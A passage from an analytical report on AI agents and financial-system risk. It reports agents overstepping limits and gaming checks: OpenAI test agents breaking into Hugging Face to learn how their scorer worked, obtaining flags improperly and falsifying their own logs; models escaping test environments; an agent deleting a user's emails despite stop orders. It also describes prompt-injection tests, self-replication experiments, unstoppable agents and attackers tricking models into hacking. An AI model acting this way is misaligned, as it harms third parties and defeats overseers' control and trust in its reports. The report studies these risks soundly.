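The security company Trend Micro describes a third case, in which a group compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026. An AI agent supported the group at every stage from entry onwards.

All three attacks were mainly thefts of information. To stop a bank's payments, an attacker must instead reach the systems that send the money and keep them out of service while the bank tries to restore them. None of the three cases shows that agents can do this, let alone at several banks on the same day.

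### Money and verified accounts

A short seller needs an account with a broker, and brokers must check their customers' identities. They also demand collateral. An attacker who expects shares in the fictional Arden Bank to fall by 30% and wants to make €36 million must sell €120 million of shares short. If the broker asks for collateral worth half the position, the attacker needs €60 million before the attack begins. Options would require less money, but investigators would look first for unusually large purchases made just before a cyberattack.

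AI agents do little to solve this problem. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that could support themselves financially, points out that an agent has no legal identity and so struggles to use ordinary banks. It suggests cryptocurrency instead, because anyone can create a wallet without identification. But a wallet doesn't give access to a stockbroker, so the attacker would still need a stolen identity, a shell company or a person willing to open the account. The Atlantic Council expects agents to produce false identities in large numbers to get past identity checks, but it cites no case in which they have.

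Agents that earn their own money are also rarer than advertising suggests. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes a study of more than 1,900 crypto projects by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic group. Most platforms that claimed to offer AI agents showed no clear evidence that the agents traded autonomously, although investors valued the platforms' tokens at more than $3 billion in total.

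A state could pay for a campaign more easily. North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to figures quoted by the Atlantic Council. The annual total is about half the value of the futures that one company sold during the Flash Crash. The think tank says agents could expand these thefts in future, but it does not attribute the 2025 thefts to them.

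An attacker could also hijack agents that already have access to other people's accounts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated copies of more than 50 services, including PayPal, Robinhood and Gmail. In one type of test, an outsider tried to hijack a user's agent through prompt injection. In one example, the outsider spread innocent-looking requests across the user's email, messages and calendar, which together led the agent to send the outsider money.

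Attacks of this kind succeeded less often in services that handle money, such as PayPal, than in email and messaging. In the money services, agents often ignored even obvious planted instructions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of those services. This is mildly reassuring, but the PayPal example began in other apps, so caution inside the payment service isn't enough. The tests also involved single harmful actions in a simulation, so they don't show that anyone could take over thousands of real accounts and make them trade together.

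### Persuasion and impersonation

The strongest real evidence that AI can help attackers take large sums from a bank comes from a fraud that relied on persuasion. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request, and Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers. The fraudsters obtained €95 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Its two unnamed sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Both banks declined to comment.

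In a smaller, earlier case in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with fake versions of several of the firm's executives, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*.

In both cases, people apparently chose the victim and the story, and AI supplied a convincing voice or face. Neither account describes an agent that ran the fraud by itself. But the Fideuram case shows that a small deception can work if it reaches someone with authority. A similar call might persuade a company's treasurer to withdraw its deposits from a bank, or a technician to reset a password, though nothing like that happened in either case.

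AI-assisted fraud is still small compared with what would harm an economy. The Atlantic Council cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-enabled schemes, less than North Korea's hackers took from Bybit alone. The FBI thinks the true figure is higher.

### Coordinating many agents

OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that the attackers in Taiwan ran up to eight agents at once. The agents looked for weaknesses, evaluated them, attacked, and used the results to improve the next attempt. GTG-1002 also ran groups of agents against several organisations at once. Far larger numbers are possible, since METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the unplanned attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

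All these agents were doing the same kind of work. The campaign against regional banks would need hacking, trading and rumours to happen in the right order, which is harder because the tasks run at different speeds. An intrusion may take four days or four months, and a short position costs more in fees the longer it stays open. The bank can easily refute a rumour that comes before the outage, and may already have explained the outage if the rumour comes a day later.

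In tests, a trading agent may have learned to match its social media posts to its trades, but no public experiment has combined trading and rumours with an intrusion. A person could coordinate some of an attack with a spreadsheet and a telephone. Agents would be more useful once the attack had begun, when attackers might have to respond to several banks, exchanges and news outlets within minutes.

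### Staying hidden

The known attacks with agents left unusually good evidence. Dream says it recovered the Taiwan agents' "complete operational workspace" and used it to reconstruct the whole campaign. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude kept detailed files on what it had found and stolen so that different people could take over the work. The agents also sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a human hacker could work. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and banned the accounts.

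This evidence is biased because it excludes attacks that nobody noticed. Even when an attack is detected, it may not be clear who was responsible. Dream had the agents' own files but didn't attribute the attack to any particular group. The researcher Brianna Rosen, quoted by the Atlantic Council, argues that attribution will get harder as agents learn to change their tactics and hide their origins.

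Attackers who work quickly have less need to hide. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and the Taiwan attack lasted four. A thief who has copied the records and left may not care if the victim finds out a week later. But attackers who want several banks to fail together must break into them one by one and then wait, and each extra day inside a bank's systems gives its staff another chance to notice them.

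The trades are even harder to hide. The attacker has to open a short position before the attack, and investigators can later ask brokers who held one. Mark Jakob, for example, faced charges six days after the Emulex hoax.

### Cashing out

The Fideuram fraud gives a rough idea of how much a thief keeps. The bank quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover about €53 million. Some €36 million passed through a network of foreign accounts into cryptocurrency and is still missing. These rounded figures leave about €6 million unexplained. The fraudsters may therefore have kept a little over a third of what they took, before paying anyone who helped them move it.

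Cryptocurrency makes this easier because transfers are final. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that giving agents cryptocurrency wallets could let them cause harm in new ways, and call for research into preventing that harm before the practice spreads. Agents could plausibly split a large sum into thousands of small payments and react quickly when an exchange blocks one of them.

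However, most things a thief might buy with millions in stolen cryptocurrency are still sold for ordinary currency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from IC3, explains that regulators concentrate on the points where people exchange one for the other. Many criminals and agents also prefer stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, and the two largest issuers can freeze them. Profits from short selling are more exposed than stolen coins because they begin in a named account at a regulated broker.

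An attacker who only wants to cause damage can skip this step. A hostile government that disrupted another country's banks wouldn't have to short any shares, so investigators would have no profits to trace.

### How the chances multiply

An attacker who is good at every task can still easily fail at the whole campaign. Suppose a campaign has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage has a 5% chance of detection, which ends the campaign. An undetected attempt has a 90% chance of success.

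The chance of getting through one stage at the first attempt is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%.

An attacker who fails a stage unnoticed might be able to retry it once. The first attempt has a 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 chance of failing unnoticed, and the second then has the same 0.855 chance of succeeding as the first. The retry raises the chance of passing a stage to 0.855 + 0.095 × 0.855 = 0.936 and the chance of completing the campaign to 52%. If the risk of detection on each attempt doubles to 10%, the chance of completing the campaign falls to 29%.

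| Chance of detection per attempt | No retries | One retry per stage | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| 5% | 21% | 52% | 57% |
| 10% | 12% | 29% | 31% |

Agents can keep retrying because they don't get tired and cost little to run. But when each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection, allowing unlimited retries instead of one per stage raises the chance of success only from 52% to 57%. In this example, reducing the risk of detection helps an attacker more than improving its hacking skill. With one retry per stage, halving the risk raises the chance of success to 69%, while making every undetected attempt work raises it only to 60%.

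A campaign against a region's banks would also need several attacks to succeed. If each has a 52% chance, the chance that attacks on five chosen banks all succeed is about 4%. An attacker who tried thirty banks and would accept any five seems to have much better odds, with about fifteen expected successes. GTG-1002 worked a little like this, with about 30 targets and a handful of intrusions. But banks share warnings, so discovery at one could end the attack on all thirty.

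All these inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. In reality, a bank that has noticed one strange login will watch more closely for the next, which lowers the attacker's chances. But a weakness in software that many banks use could let the attacker into all of them with a single success.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

A campaign could also continue after the authorities had found it. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might deploy such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere.

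An ordinary agent stops when its operator, its developer or the company renting out the computer cuts it off. An unstoppable one would pay for its own computing from a wallet that no bank controls and keep copies of itself on many machines, so switching off one machine would not stop it. In the campaign against regional banks, such agents could go on spreading rumours or demanding ransoms after police arrested the people behind them.

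Allen and colleagues write that models have copied themselves on a single machine in experiments, but that copying themselves to outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", partly because agents struggle with the identity checks needed to rent computers. They published their survey in June 2026 and kept this statement in the version of 21 August.

That caveat was already too strong. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, most of them at the research group Palisade, had reported that, in an experiment, an openly published model broke into a computer in another country, installed a working copy of itself there, and had the copy do the same to the next machine. It made copies on three machines in under three hours without human help. But the researchers had set up all the machines themselves, given each a simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and told the model where to find its targets.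 They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding poorly defended computers powerful enough to run the model.

Models can copy themselves to other computers under favourable conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that they could survive on the open internet. Air and colleagues report that success rates in the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. The absence of spontaneous attempts matters less for deliberate misuse, because a malicious operator would tell the model to copy itself.

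A rogue agent could probably be stopped, because it would still need computers, whose owners can unplug them, and money that other people accept. It might be very hard to remove every copy of the agent but much easier to stop enough of them to end a campaign.

### Models without a developer watching

GTG-1002 used a model that ran on Anthropic's own systems, so the company could see the attack and stop it. An attacker can avoid this by running a downloaded copy of an open (or open-weight) model, though these models have the four-to-eight-month lag that Breeden described.

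The size of the gap depends on the task. In the copying experiment, the best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Of the two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also scored 33% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B scored 27%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 15% but behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 72%. Each result comes from fewer than 100 runs.

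Refusals are also a weaker barrier in an open-weight model, because its user can retrain it to stop refusing. Many can be made to comply even without retraining. In another part of Chen and colleagues' tests, the user was the attacker and asked the agent directly to do something harmful. An agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied in 59.6% of cases, more than any other they tested. Closed models resisted such requests much better, but even the most resistant agent in the study complied with about a quarter of them. The researchers had used an AI system to find requests that worked, so an unskilled attacker would probably succeed less often.

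Attackers can easily get the program that runs the model. The Taiwan attackers used agents such as OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and spread rapidly after its release in November 2025. OpenClaw works with both open and closed models, so its use doesn't prove that the attackers relied on an open one.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders some time to repair the weaknesses that the closed models can find. That time is short for a bank, which may need months to test and install changes to old systems.

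### Which capabilities are scarcest

| Function | In real attacks | Only in tests | No public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | People set the goals, agents handled the smaller steps | Tasks of up to about 16 hours | An agent that planned a financial campaign over weeks |
| Intrusion | Agents did much of the work of stealing data | Models that copied themselves to undefended computers | Agents that stopped payments at several banks |
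| Money and accounts | Large crypto thefts by a state, with no established role for agents | Hijacked agents that made payments in simulations | An agent that passed a broker's checks and traded with large sums |
| Persuasion | A cloned voice helped fraudsters take €95 million | Posts that may have been matched to trades | An AI-written rumour that caused a bank run |
| Coordination | Groups of agents on one kind of task | Trading combined with posting | Intrusion, short selling and rumours timed together |
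| Concealment | Attackers whose identity stayed uncertain after discovery | Little public evidence | Agents that waited unnoticed inside several banks |
| Cashing out | About €36 million still missing after one fraud | Little public evidence | Agents that laundered large trading profits |

The scarcest resource for a criminal seeking profit is probably money in accounts that can pass an identity check, followed by a way to withdraw the profits before investigators ask who bet on the crash. Agents have made intrusion and impersonation cheaper, but they haven't removed either limit. A criminal with a convincing fake voice can also steal from a bank directly, as the Fideuram fraudsters did, without first finding €60 million for collateral. This may be the best reason to expect AI-equipped criminals to commit more fraud but few attacks on markets.

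A hostile state has money and doesn't need a profit, but it would lack undetected access to several important banks at once and the ability to keep their payments stopped while governments and central banks respond. AI seems more likely to loosen this main constraint than any other, because agents are improving fastest at the technical work required.

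## Harm that nobody intended

An attacker has to obtain money, verified accounts and access to banks' systems. A financial firm's own software already has all three, so it can do serious damage by accident. This can happen when people install the software incorrectly, when an agent pursues its goal in ways its operator did not want, or when many properly working agents all act alike.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

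In 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a series of ordinary mistakes. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

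Knight used a program called a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares as they traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

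In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code on its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check the installation, and nobody did. On that server, the switch still activated Power Peg.

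At about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The eighth server then received 212 customer orders and kept sending out smaller orders for each one, regardless of how many shares had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, at roughly 100 shares a trade. Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the opening but couldn't quickly find its source. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

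While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because incoming orders now activated Power Peg, which was still on those servers too.

The trades also moved prices. In 75 of the companies, they made up more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, they made up over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones. Knight bore most of the loss and merged with another trading firm the following year. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

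Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

None of this required AI or malice. A firm could make the same mistakes with an AI agent, for instance by connecting a test version to a real account. The remedy would be similar, since an automatic limit on the firm's total position would block excessive orders from any program. But unlike Power Peg, which could only repeat one action, an AI agent that meets a limit may look for another way to reach its goal.

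### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The clearest real example of unintended harm is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. The benchmark's designers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not support an attack.

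According to OpenAI, a research model that it used only internally was the main driver of the incident. The models were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

The most detailed independent account comes from two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, who spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

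Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without completing their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never included such a check. Early reports, such as Fortune's in late July (2026), suggested instead that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

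This could matter for finance because firms also use automated monitors to check trades and payments. If a firm rewards an agent for results that pass the monitor, the agent may learn to satisfy the monitor instead of doing the job properly. The agents in the OpenAI test also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Investigators would depend on such records to work out what happened in a market crash.

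Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had already wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, and the investigators don't know why. An attack that runs for a day or more before anyone responsible knows about it fits the definition of loss of control, even if OpenAI could easily have switched the agents off.

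Earlier signs also appear in OpenAI's incident report, which covers agents that communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and others that caused an outage in an internal system in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

No public estimate of the financial damage is known. The independent investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also paused the training of powerful models for two weeks, according to Profile.ru's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ*, a Russian news report. These costs are small for a company of OpenAI's size and negligible for an economy.

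The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they say that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The exact counts may therefore be slightly wrong, but the main findings are probably right.

### Other agents that went too far

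OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own models. In early August, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude escaped from a test environment, according to Profile.ru. No figure for the financial damage is known.

In the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a cybersecurity test. According to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, the models carried out a hacking campaign against real people, and the institute called the incident serious. Profile.ru describes only an attempt, and it isn't clear whether anyone suffered a loss.

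*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, groups the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI together because in each one a model acted against real systems without specific authorisation. It finds signs of deception and of agents acquiring resources without permission, and calls for sustained attention from policymakers.

However, OpenAI and AISI were testing the models' ability to hack, so the agents were meant to attack something but hit the wrong target. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence that an agent with an ordinary financial task, such as adjusting a bond portfolio, would start breaking into other firms' computers.

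Profile.ru reports that someone in Australia used a personal agent built on OpenClaw to get a place at a gym. Without the owner's knowledge, the agent removed another person from the waiting list to make room. It then produced an apology but could not restore that person's place, which is the only known harm. It isn't clear who noticed first, and the account is second-hand, so the details may be unreliable.

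The case is trivial, but the agent harmed a stranger while doing something useful for its owner, who might never have known. An agent could do the same in a market without breaking into anything. In simulated markets, agents learned to spoof or to restrain their trading at other investors' expense.

### Counting the incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, backed by the British government, tries to count cases in which AI systems act against their users' wishes. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. Profile.ru reports more than 1,600 since the start of the year, though this may include cases from late 2025, because the Observatory began work that November.

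Many of these cases would not count as loss of control in the sense used here, because the user could stop the system in time. The Observatory includes any case with clear evidence that suggests scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the user doesn't share) or related behaviour. Some cases are minor rule-breaking, but others would be more worrying in a bank. Știrile ProTV describes systems that imitated their users' writing style, in effect giving themselves permission to act. A bank that accepts a written message as approval for a large payment could have trouble telling whether the customer or the agent wrote it.

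The incident counts are hard to interpret because they come from posts on the social network X. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes how researchers collected posts made between October 2025 and March 2026 that included screenshots or links to shared conversations. They used language models to help filter the posts and removed duplicates, which reduced 183,420 candidates to 698 incidents.

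A screenshot may be fake or leave out the instruction that explains the system's behaviour. People may also post more about the subject when it is in the news, as it was after Hugging Face's announcement in July. The Observatory doesn't know how many agents people are using, so a rise in incidents could reflect a rise in use. Other incidents go uncounted because most users never post about an agent's mistakes, and banks have good reasons to keep quiet about them.

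The apparent surge is also uncertain. Another anonymous page, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, puts July's count at 306 and the increase at 93.67%, which implies about 158 incidents in June. But Intelligibberish reports 319 for the last month of the earlier study. If both figures are correct and the method hasn't changed, July was not a record and June's count was unusually low. The counts are reasonable evidence that agents sometimes deceive or bypass their users outside the laboratory, but poor evidence of how often this happens or whether a typical agent is becoming more likely to do it.

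### A simulated run on an investment fund

Agents can also cause harm together when none of them breaks a rule. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents made a price fall much deeper with no attacker or false report. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested whether AI investors would start a run on a mutual fund, which pools investors' money and lets them take it out early. The European Central Bank published the article in May 2026, but the views are the researchers' own.

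*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a fund with 50 investors who own one share each. Thirty of them can either redeem their share now or stay. An investor who redeems gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay this, because selling in a hurry is costly. The investors who stay bear the extra cost. Their payoff also depends on the "fundamentals", a number up to 1 that measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The table applies the paper's formula to three levels of fundamentals.

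| Fundamentals | Pay-off from redeeming | Pay-off from staying if everyone stays | Pay-off from staying if the other 29 redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.4) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Intermediate (0.6) | 1 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Strong (0.9) | 1 | 1.80 | 1.18 |

An investor should redeem when fundamentals are weak and stay when they are strong, no matter what the others do. At the intermediate level, the best choice depends on what the others do. Everyone does well if all stay, but anyone who expects a run should join it. Bank depositors have the same problem.

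The researchers first used Q-learning agents, which learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. In the basic version of the experiment, these agents chose sensibly. They all redeemed when fundamentals were weak, stayed when fundamentals were strong, and switched together at a single point in between.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fundamentals now represented the chance that the fund would succeed, and if it failed, investors who had stayed got nothing. With fundamentals of 0.9 and nobody redeeming, an investor who stayed had a 90% chance of getting 2 and a 10% chance of getting nothing. The average is still 1.80, so an investor who cares only about average returns should make the same choice as before. But all the Q-learning agents redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong.

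The way the agents learned explains this. Each kept one score for redeeming and another for staying. After each round, the new score for the chosen action was 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest pay-off. Suppose fundamentals are 0.9 and the other 29 agents are redeeming. Staying pays 1.31 if the fund succeeds and nothing if it defaults, or 1.18 on average, so it is the better choice. But if an agent's score for staying is 1.18 and the fund defaults twice in a row, the score drops to 1.06 and then to 0.95. Redeeming, which always pays 1, now looks better. The agent then rarely stays, so it gets few chances to correct the score.

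Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Dou and colleagues found a similar flaw in their trading agents and called it "artificial stupidity". The trading agents earned more because of it, whereas the agents in the fund all ended up worse off than if they had stayed.

Language models behaved differently. The researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 model to decide separately for each of the 30 investors, and included the pay-off formula in the instructions. The model worked out the average return, so the risk of default made little difference, and no investor redeemed when fundamentals were strong. At intermediate levels, some investors redeemed and others stayed, even though their instructions were identical. In its written reasoning, the model reached different conclusions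 about what the other investors would do. A fund manager whose customers behaved this way would find it hard to predict how much cash to keep for redemptions.

Language-model investors made more consistent decisions when each received slightly different private information about the fundamentals. This makes them easier to predict but doesn't necessarily make the fund safer, because investors who use similar rules will leave together once their information becomes bad enough.

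The experiment shows that the type of AI can determine whether a run starts, but it provides much less evidence about how likely a real run is. The Q-learning agents were very simple, the researchers relied on one language model, and a real fund might be able to suspend redemptions. Real investors also don't have a formula for what they will get. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a newer DeepSeek model sold shares every time it saw an unsourced headline. Language models may therefore hold their investments only when they have clear and reliable information, which is rare in a panic.

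### When customers' agents move deposits

Anand and colleagues think their approach also applies to bank runs. Barr warned of a similar problem, that legitimate agents could empty a bank within minutes, but he put more weight on speed. A bank in trouble needs time to raise cash, and Silicon Valley Bank did not have enough time.

Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and cash of 10, and needs six hours to arrange a central bank loan of 30. If worried customers withdraw 1.5 an hour by hand, they will have taken out 9 by the time the loan arrives, and the bank can pay them all. If agents manage 12 of the deposits and withdraw all 12 in the first ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash, although the loan would have covered the withdrawals more than twice over. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that agents could cause a bank to fail without controlling most of its deposits. Each agent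 would have acted in its customer's interest by withdrawing early.

Agents could also make deposits less stable even without a panic. Many people leave money in an account that pays little interest because moving it is a nuisance, and banks rely on this when they lend the money for years. An agent could compare rates every morning and move the money for a small gain. Banks would then have to pay more interest or hold more cash. This would be good for savers and wouldn't cause a crisis by itself, but a bank that had just lost deposits to a competitor would have less cash if a panic followed.

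This remains conjecture, because no known bank run has involved customers' agents. The closest simulation is probably *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which uses a language model to decide whether each depositor withdraws. The depositors respond to the bank's condition and to what others tell them through a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023. But they represent people, so the simulation can't show how agents acting for customers would behave. It also limits how many withdrawals the bank can process at once, and such a limit would slow agents down too.

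Deposit insurance would help too, if agents took it into account. The risk is therefore probably greatest at banks with many large business accounts, and it would grow if companies let agents move their cash without a treasurer's approval.

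## Deliberate misuse and loss of control compared

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. In the same month, hackers deliberately used agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. About 700 agents took part in the accidental attack, while the hackers in Taiwan ran at most eight at a time. But the hackers stole about 2,500 personnel records, whereas for OpenAI the attack on Hugging Face led only to investigations and a pause in training.

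The size of an attack is therefore a poor guide to what it achieves. The table compares deliberate misuse and loss of control on seven points that affect how much economic harm each could do.

| | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Target and moment | The operator can pick the weakest bank and the worst day | The agent goes wherever its task and its access lead |
| Reaction to defences | The operator can change the tools, the target or the whole plan | The agent may look for another route to the same goal |
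| Concealment | The operator hides both the attack and his or her identity | The agent may hide its actions, but the developer has a known address |
| Stopping point | The operator has enough money, has done enough damage or runs out of funds | The task ends, the computing runs out or someone steps in |
| Access to the strongest models | Usually late, or through deception | Immediate, and sometimes with reduced safeguards |
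| Who can switch it off | The operator, who doesn't want to, and whoever hosts the model | The developer, if it notices in time and the system runs on its computers |
| Evidence left behind | A motive and often a profit, but few logs if the operator deletes them | Extensive logs, some perhaps falsified, but no motive and no profit |

### Where the contrast is weaker than it looks

Deliberate misuse and loss of control differ most clearly in the choice of target. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. A similar agent would attack a bank only if the bank had something useful for its task, such as money to pay for computing. A person who deliberately misuses an agent can choose a bank simply because it is weak.

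Deliberate misuse and loss of control differ less in how they respond to defences. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes an attack observed by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. After the attacker's model failed to exploit a vulnerability, it rated the target as having little value and looked for a better one, though no human had asked it to change target. So an agent can get round an obstacle without help. A person can also change the aim of the attack, for instance by giving up on a bank's computers and starting a rumour about the bank instead.

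People can't always stop an agent they have set running, and a criminal could have the same trouble as any other user. Il Foglio reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for approval, but it began deleting her messages by the hundred. She told it to stop from her phone, without effect, and had to shut it down at her computer.

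Attackers can also narrow the gap in models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that in several cases attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The North Korean group Kimsuky runs models on its own machines, where no developer can read its instructions. Others keep using a better model and lie to it. According to Il Foglio, an agent used by a pro-Chinese group accepted the claim that an attack was an authorised security test, much as Claude did for GTG-1002.

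The evidence so far suggests that rogue agents are bad at concealment, which helps defenders. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from a project that expects AI to change society gradually, calls them "incompetent at hiding their traces". OpenAI's agents did try to cover their tracks in many cases during the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). But as with deliberate attacks, any well-hidden cases remain unknown.

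### The case for misuse as the greater danger

The argument for putting deliberate misuse first has four premises:

1. The same attack does much more damage at some times and places than at others.
2. An attacker can choose the time and place, while accidents strike at random.
3. An attacker adapts when defenders respond.
4. An attacker wants the damage to last.

If all four are true, an attacker will do more harm than an accident involving an equally capable system.

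There is good evidence that timing matters. In the New York Fed's simulation, stopping a large bank's payments had about 50% more impact in the weeks when the pandemic took hold than in the rest of 2020. The Flash Crash followed a sale no larger than two others that the market had absorbed in the previous year.

Accidents may not happen at random times. A trading agent is more likely to misbehave in conditions unlike those in its training, and a panic is usually unlike them. If some models also learn that market stress is profitable, as the Bank of England fears, accidents will cluster in periods of stress. An attacker must already have access when a panic begins, and may have only a few days before the central bank acts. Attackers probably do have an advantage in timing, but a smaller one than the argument implies.

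Attackers adapt, and the Unit 42 case suggests that agents can do so to some extent unprompted, but only towards a goal they already have. A person who wants a bank run knows to spread a new rumour if the bank denies the first, but an agent pursuing a test score has no reason to take depositors' beliefs into account.

The weakest premise is that attackers want lasting damage. Most criminals want money, and they need working banks and markets to collect it. A short seller has to buy the shares back, and a victim can't pay a ransom if payments have stopped. In May 2021 an attack by the ransomware group DarkSide led to the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. The group then said it wanted to make money, not create problems for society. A hostile government is more likely to want lasting damage, but many governments have large investments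 in the countries they might attack. North Korea has few such investments, but even its hackers need a working market to sell stolen cryptocurrency in.

The argument is therefore strong for a hostile state at or near war, and much weaker for criminals. It also rests on comparing equally capable systems, but attackers usually have to use less capable ones.

### The case for loss of control as the greater danger

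The opposing argument also has four premises, though its supporters often leave the last one unstated:

1. A developer's newest system is more capable than anything attackers can use.
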